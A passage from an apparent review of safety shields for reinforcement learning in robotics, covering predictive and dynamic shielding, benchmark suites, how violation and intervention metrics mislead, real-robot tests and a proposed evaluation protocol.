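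The factor $\gamma^n$ can't explain this pattern. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 0.99 for one step, 0.95 for five and 0.91 for nine. A more likely explanation is that a one-step plan relies almost entirely on the value estimate, which is poor at first. Simulating five steps can show that the robot fits through the gap, which gives the policy useful data for improving its estimates. The search would then matter most early in training, when the estimates are worst. This was only one task, and others may need a longer horizon.

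Longer plans quickly require much more computation. In the same task, the number of expansions needed to explore ten states at the full depth grew roughly exponentially between $n = 2$ and $n = 9$. Each state in the tree also needs its own recovery check. With a recovery horizon of 40 steps, checking 1,000 states could take up to 40,000 simulated steps for a single decision.

Planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per intervention step, which is four times too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second. At 10 metres per second, the car would travel 4 metres before the planner finished. The program was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is possible. A designer could also interrupt the planner and let the backup policy act, which would keep the car safe but lose the benefit of planning. Planning is harder on larger systems, and Ambadkar and colleagues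 describe existing predictive shields as often intractable for high-dimensional, nonlinear ones.

Like the old shield, the dynamic shield requires an exact, deterministic model. In these tests, the robots could also observe the current angle of every wall. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that the standard, robust and dynamic versions of predictive shielding all need a representation of the safe states.

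### When waiting is the best plan

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to small worlds with a finite number of states. Dyna-Q keeps a table with the value of every action in every state, and updates it from both real steps and extra steps simulated with a learned model. If an obstacle appears after training, the table is out of date, and correcting it takes many more steps.

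At each step, their shield checks whether the agent's current policy would remain safe for the next $n$ steps. If not, it does the following:

1. It copies the part of the table that covers states within $n + 1$ steps.
2. It simulates random actions in this area, replaces the unsafe ones as the shield would, and updates the copy with the results.
3. The agent usually takes the best action according to the copy, and occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action too before the agent carries it out.

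The shield then discards the copy. If it changed the original table, a briefly blocked route would still look bad after it reopened. The occasional random action helps the agent escape if a short planning horizon sends it in circles.

Jin and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds with at most 49 squares. In one world, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table shows how many steps the agent needed compared with the shortest possible path, averaged over several starting squares.

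| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrained in the new world | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.7 s |
| Shield that stops the agent | never arrived | 1.00 | 0.7 s (gate) |
| Predictive shield, $n = 0$ | never arrived | 1.07 | 0.9 s (gate) |
| Predictive shield, $n = 1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.2 s, 0.9 s |
| Predictive shield, $n = 2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.8 s, 1.0 s |

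Stopping was the worst possible reaction to a permanent obstacle but the best one to a gate that was about to open. The stopping shield benefited from lucky timing, since going around would have been faster if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later. From one starting square, the retrained agent took a 13-step detour around a gate that would soon have opened. With $n = 1$, the predictive shield started on the detour, but turned back when the gate was open at the third step and arrived four steps sooner.

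One step of planning was enough here because most of the old table was still correct. As in the theorem for the dynamic shield, a short plan works well if it ends with good value estimates. Jin and colleagues argue that the updated copy converges to the best safe values if the model is complete, the environment doesn't change and the horizon covers every state the agent can reach. With a shorter horizon, the result may not be optimal.

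Obstacles that move freely are much harder to handle. If an obstacle can move one square at a time, it could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. A shield that must rule out every possible collision would leave the agent almost nowhere to go. Jin and colleagues also question whether the tree search in dynamic model predictive shielding is feasible for long horizons and many dimensions, especially with such obstacles.

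### Better training with the same replacement actions

If much of the loss comes from poor learning, a designer can also improve the training and leave the replacement actions unchanged. The shield with a Gaussian process model does not plan for reward, and its backup policy only steers towards a safe equilibrium. Even so, its reward was 22.9 on *obstacle2*, compared with 20.2 for the dynamic shield, and 15.5 on *obstacle4*, compared with 11.3. It did worse on the cart and pole, with 30.7 compared with the dynamic shield's 65.1.

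Its learned policy trains inside the model, without a shield, starting from states that the real system has visited. If a simulated run breaks a safety rule, the run ends and collects no more reward. The policy can therefore learn in simulation that steering around an obstacle increases its reward, whereas in a real attempt the backup policy might take over. This probably explains the good results on the obstacle tasks, although the paper doesn't test it separately.

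Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried every combination of their three changes to the simulated quadcopter's training: filtering the actions, starting in safe states and penalising corrections. The filter itself did not plan for reward. The penalty was $\alpha \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2$, where $\hat{a}$ is the proposed action, $a$ the corrected one and $\alpha$ a weight. Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training, and starting in safe states sped up learning and raised the final return. Using all three changes gave the highest return. The penalty was the most delicate of the three, because its weight determines how much the policy comes to rely on the filter.

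| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
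| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty weight, the policy proposed unsafe actions and relied on the filter to correct them, so it failed without the filter. With $\alpha = 10$, it earned the same return with or without the filter, about 3 points lower than with $\alpha = 1$, and its commands were smoother. But every policy still broke the safety limits in some tests without the filter, so the filter is still needed even with a high penalty. The few violations during filtered training occurred because the filter used softened constraints.

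Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3. It needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, so it took about twice as long overall in this simulator. The extra time matters less if each step is slow anyway. In the more detailed simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare policies for a real drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

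The flights with the real drone also show that an ordinary penalty can provide most of the gain. Training with the filter raised the reward from 263.5 to 316.1. A policy trained without the filter, but with a penalty of 1 for each violation, earned 311.7, which captures over 90% of that improvement. The filter made a bigger difference to safety during training, when violations occurred in 6.3% of steps with the filter, compared with 14.3% with the penalty alone and 47.7% with neither. Those violations all happened in simulation, but each could mean a crash for a drone that has to learn in the real world.

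## How are cautious controllers tested?

Researchers test cautious controllers mostly in short simulated episodes, with only a few training runs per method. These tests can show that a shield prevents accidents during training, but rarely whether the protection lasts in longer runs or how much it reduces reward. The usual measures also make both easy to misjudge.

### From balancing poles to walking robots

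The simplest test beds are the pendulum and the cart-pole, which have two and four state variables respectively. Their equations are known, so a researcher can give the shield an exact model and trace any failure to its cause. Both systems are unstable when upright, so a poor controller soon breaks a limit. But good results on such small systems don't show that a method will work on one with forty variables.

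*safe-control-gym* (2021) is a software suite that simulates a cart and pole, a quadcopter that only moves up and down, and a quadcopter that flies in a vertical plane. The controller has to hold a position or follow a path. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) explains that earlier test environments did not give controllers access to what engineers know about a system, which many shields need. The suite provides the system's equations, and it can add disturbances or vary the system at random. For this reason, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is better suited than Safety Gym, an older set of robot tasks, to research on moving controllers from simulation to real robots. For example, a researcher can make the simulated quadcopter heavier than the shield was designed for and measure when the guarantee fails.

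Navigation tasks are better for studying lost reward because obstacles, such as the rotating walls in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, often lie between the robot and its goal. If the obstacles stand still, however, a wheeled robot can always make itself safe by stopping, which is much harder for a walking robot.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known collection of larger tasks, which includes navigation tasks and walking robots. According to Oh and colleagues, who used it for their Goal and Circle tests, it provides more than 40 observed variables and no information about the dynamics. A shield that predicts ahead therefore has to learn a model or use the simulator itself as a perfect model.

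Scores from different papers on the same Safety-Gymnasium task are hard to compare because the papers may have set up the task differently. *SafeDreamer* (2023) changed the state description to make a model easier to learn, and rearranged the cameras. Oh and colleagues ended episodes at the first violation when they trained the unshielded policy, whereas methods with a cost limit usually let the episode continue.

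In MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026, the software generates the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the two match exactly. In one world, the agent has to reach a goal while an adversary patrols the grid. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 point if the adversary catches it, and loses 0.01 points for every step. The adversary follows a fixed route, but the shield guards against the worst possible move at any time. In five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the adversary. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the adversary kept catching it.

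Grid worlds like this can show whether a shield's calculations are correct and how a stricter risk limit affects the reward. They reveal nothing about errors in the model, and the software can handle only a small number of states.

### Replacing, projecting or masking actions

In an early benchmark, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of preventing unsafe actions, called replacement, projection and masking. Replacement substitutes a safe action, chosen at random in the main tests. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the unsafe one. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

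Krasowski and colleagues tested controllers on two tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a quadcopter in place despite random disturbances. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each and used the same set of safe states for all three corrections. Every shielded controller stayed safe throughout training, while the unshielded ones still broke the rules after their rewards had levelled off.

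On the quadcopter, replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods and needed fewer interventions than projection. Projection tended to leave the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Masking worked well with a short list of possible actions but gave mixed results when the quadcopter's actions were continuous. Subtracting a constant from the reward at each intervention raised the average reward of both replacement and projection above that of the unshielded controllers.

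Random replacements may not work as well in other tasks. Both tasks tested reward the controller for staying close to an equilibrium that is far from the safety limits, so a safe action seldom reduces the reward much. Banerjee and colleagues later found that the choice of replacement can matter a great deal when the goal lies behind an obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues leave open how important the choice is in more complex tasks. Their finding about penalties has held up better, since both Markgraf and colleagues and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that penalising corrections helps.

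### How the usual measures mislead

Some researchers report the share of visited states that were safe, which is easy to mistake for the chance that a whole run is safe. Suppose a controller completes many runs of 1,000 steps, and 99.9% of the states it visits are safe. That is an average of one unsafe state per run, which is compatible with very different results:

| How the unsafe states are distributed | Runs without a violation |
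|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0% |
| At random | 37% |
| All in one run out of every 1,000 | 99.9% |

A controller that crashes at the last step of every run also scores 99.9%.

The number of violations recorded depends partly on whether an episode ends at the first one. If it does, each episode adds at most one to the total, but if the episode continues, a robot lying on the ground may add one at every step. A total for the whole of training also doesn't show when the violations happened. Someone who plans to use the final policy would be more reassured by fifty violations at the start and none afterwards than by fifty spread evenly.

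Interventions are even harder to interpret because the shield may have rejected a safe action, as with the hopping robot whose shield intervened at every step. It would therefore be wrong to count a shielded controller's interventions as accidents when comparing them with an unshielded controller's violations.

Definitions of an intervention differ too. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count only corrections of at least 10% of the command. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues report the share of steps on which the shield changed the action. For masking, they report the ratio of the average size of the set of safe actions during an episode to its size at the equilibrium. As they write it, this ratio rises when the policy has more freedom, while the share of changed steps falls.

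Return has a similar problem, because it depends on whether a violation ends the run. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports how long runs lasted when a simulated humanoid, the Unitree H1, had to walk at high speed. When a run ended as soon as the robot broke a joint limit or collided with itself, the unshielded policy lasted a median of 2.6 seconds, and two versions of the shield lasted 3.0 and 3.1 seconds. But when only a fall or the time limit ended a run, the unshielded policy lasted about as long as the shielded ones.

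The shield in that test kept the robot within its limits but did not improve its balance, and every shielded run ended in a fall. "No violations" refers only to the rules that the shield enforces.

### A close look at one table

RAMPS, the shield with a learned linear model, has some of the best published results on simulated walking robots. Ambadkar and colleagues compared it with SauteRL, CUP and P3O, which maximise reward while treating safety as a constraint. The table shows total violations during training.

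| Method | SafeHopper | SafeCheetah | SafeAnt | SafeHumanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 703 ± 78 | 183 ± 25 | 1,221 ± 203 | 319 ± 106 |
| CUP | 673 ± 63 | 122 ± 22 | 1,883 ± 221 | 172 ± 90 |
| P3O | 620 ± 6 | 185 ± 8 | 1,481 ± 446 | 183 ± 45 |
| RAMPS, simple model, PPO | 193 ± 44 | 7 ± 7 | 162 ± 42 | 137 ± 134 |
| RAMPS, richer model, PPO | 172 ± 15 | 26 ± 17 | 111 ± 23 | 154 ± 25 |
| RAMPS, richer model, SAC | 49 ± 10 | 21 ± 4 | 242 ± 38 | 11 ± 7 |

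The simple model uses the original state variables, and the richer one uses features from a neural network. The algorithms that train the policy are PPO, which learns only from recent data, and SAC, which also reuses older data.

On SafeHopper, the best version of RAMPS had 92% fewer violations than the best constrained method, 49 compared with 620. But that version uses SAC, while the constrained methods SauteRL and P3O are variants of PPO, so the comparison changes the learning algorithm as well as the safety method. With PPO, RAMPS had 172 violations, still 72% fewer than the best constrained method.

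The learning algorithm matters even more on SafeHumanoid, where switching from PPO to SAC reduced RAMPS's violations from 154 to 11. With PPO and the richer model, RAMPS had slightly fewer violations than CUP, which had 172, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. On SafeAnt, SAC more than doubled the number of violations, though RAMPS still had far fewer than any constrained method. The table doesn't include an unshielded policy trained with SAC, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on SafeHumanoid comes from the shield.

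The SafeCheetah results show why violation counts should be reported together with reward. The simple model led to the fewest violations, 7, so someone who looked only at the table would choose its more conservative shield. But it also led to a lower reward than the richer model. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that the simple model has larger errors, so the shield needs wider margins and makes bigger corrections. These corrections kept the policy from learning to get as much reward.

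Ambadkar and colleagues also helped the constrained methods by subtracting 100 points for each violation and ending the episode. When these methods had only a cost of 1 per violation, without the penalty or early ending, none learned a safe or successful policy within the training budget. The comparison therefore gave them a better chance than their usual setup would have. Their results may also depend on the size of the penalty, and a different one might have worked better.

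RAMPS reduces violations during training but does not eliminate them. It must collect data before it has a useful model, and Ambadkar and colleagues do not require the first policy to be safe. Its violation curves level off much earlier than those of the other methods, which suggests that many of its violations happened early in training.

A harder version of SafeHumanoid limits 21 speeds at once, including joint speeds. In this test, RAMPS had 256 violations and reached a reward of about 5,000. The constrained methods had more than 3,000 violations, and their reward levelled off near 500. The shield seems to have helped with the task here as well as with safety.

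Ambadkar and colleagues also tested dynamic model predictive shielding, which had done well in Banerjee and colleagues' 13 tasks. It failed to train stably on the walking robots, as did three other methods. All four had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps, an average of at least one every 30 steps. Dynamic model predictive shielding was designed for systems with an exact model and a reliable way back to safety, so its failure here doesn't contradict the earlier results. The failure does show that success on small navigation tasks is a poor guide to performance on walking robots.

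### Tests on real robots

Hardware tests are still small, but several have appeared since 2025. Wu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in a game against a person. As attacker, the robot had to reach a line before time ran out, and as defender, it had to keep the person from doing so. The safety rules were the same as in their simulated game. The table shows the number of successful and safe trials out of ten.

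| Training method | Attack: success | Attack: safe | Defence: success | Defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a shield | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

As a defender, the robot trained with CPO had a perfect safety record but never succeeded. It moved passively across the field without challenging the person. As an attacker, it broke a safety rule in every trial.

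If a robot is safe in eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true safety rate is still wide, from 44% to 97%. Over both roles, the shielded robot was safe in 17 of 20 trials and the robot whose training episodes ended at a violation was safe in 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The robot trained with a penalty was safe in 8, and the gap between it and the shielded robot is much harder to explain by chance.

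The opponent's behaviour also varied, so the methods were not tested under identical conditions. The person reached higher speeds against the shielded robot than against any other, on average 2.1 metres per second when the robot attacked, compared with 1.3 against CPO. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the shielded robot faced more demanding play.

Muraccioli and colleagues measured how well a shield's protection carried over from simulation to a real H1 humanoid. The policy had already been trained to respect some of the limits. Without the shield, it broke a limit 3.1 times per second in simulation and 10.0 times per second on the real robot. With the better version of the shield, it broke none in simulation and 0.8 per second on the real robot. The robot's weight in the manufacturer's model was off by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the total, and the researchers could only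 partly correct the error.

The 92% reduction in violations on the real robot comes almost entirely from motor torque limits, which accounted for about 9 of the 10 violations per second. The shield eliminated the torque violations, but simply capping the torque would probably have done the same. Violations of the joint speed limits fell from 1.05 to 0.80 per second with one version of the shield and rose to 1.32 with the other. Each version ran for only about a minute, so even the direction of these changes is uncertain. Because of the risk to the hardware, the researchers used only simulation for their 200 trials of how long the robot stays up.

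The same shield worked better on a Kinova robot arm, which is bolted down and can't fall. From an unfamiliar starting position, the unshielded policy exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. The shield kept the arm within its limits. In ordinary movements that didn't come close to a limit, the shield made no measurable difference to the arm's path.

*CBF-RL* (2025) tests a shield that is present only during training. The trained policy then controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid without the shield, and the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. This shows that a policy can learn safer behavior from a shield, but nothing checks its actions after training. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests, every policy still sometimes broke the limits without its filter.

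Real-world learning is the hardest test, because a robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested a shield on a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 2, in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Their shield becomes more conservative where its approximate model doesn't match the real robot. They report that the robot could learn safely with minimal human intervention. In such tests, the number of human interventions is as important as the number of safety violations.

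### A test that would answer both questions

Most of these experiments use the same episode length for training and testing. Few report how reward changes with episode length, although the ranking of two controllers may reverse in longer runs. Many also lack a carefully tuned unshielded policy for comparison, even though an ordinary penalty brought most of the gain in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments on a real drone.

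Studies also usually use too few training runs. With five runs per method, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reward only if that difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 runs per method. Safety needs even more data, because if all five runs are safe, the true chance of a violation in a given run could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

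A better experiment would show how long the protection lasts and what it costs in reward:

1. **State the rules.** Researchers should give the episode length in training and in testing, all the shield's horizons, and the model it uses. They should define a violation, and say whether it ends the run and whether the reported return includes penalties.
2. **Test longer runs.** After training, the same policy should run for 1, 5 and 25 times the training length. A graph should show the share of runs that are still free of violations at each step. If the risk is constant, this share falls by the same percentage over every equal stretch of time. A steeper fall beyond the training length suggests that the controller is failing in unfamiliar states. A second set of runs should include an error in the shield's model, such as a wrong mass.
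3. **Compare the right controllers.** The test should include an ordinary unshielded policy, the same policy with a shield added afterwards, and a policy trained with the shield. It also needs an unshielded policy with a penalty that the researchers have tuned as carefully as the shield. The backup policy alone shows how much reward the system can earn without a learned policy. On small systems, researchers can also calculate the best safe controller, which separates the cost of the safety rule from the cost of an imperfect shield or imperfect training.
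4. **Report return twice.** At each length, one figure should stop counting reward at the first violation, and the other should let the run continue. Neither should discount later rewards, because discounting hides most of what happens late in a run.
5. **Check the interventions.** Besides their number and size, researchers should estimate how many were unnecessary. In a simulator, they can return to the same state, carry out the blocked action and search for a way to stay safe afterwards. If they find one that lasts, the shield was conservative.
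6. **Use enough runs.** Twenty training runs per method would be a reasonable minimum for comparing rewards. If 300 independent test runs contain no violation, the chance of one in a run is below 1% with 95% confidence. Runs of the same policy share its weaknesses, so 300 runs of one policy describe only that policy and not the training method.

In simulation, the longer tests need not take much computing time. RAMPS takes at most 0.4 milliseconds per step on average, so checking every action in 300 runs of 5,000 steps would take about ten minutes. Training 20 policies per method takes the most computing time, but a cart and pole or a small quadcopter would be enough for a first test. On a real robot, 300 long runs are rarely practical, but researchers can still report the number of trials and a confidence interval, and let a few runs continue well past the training length.
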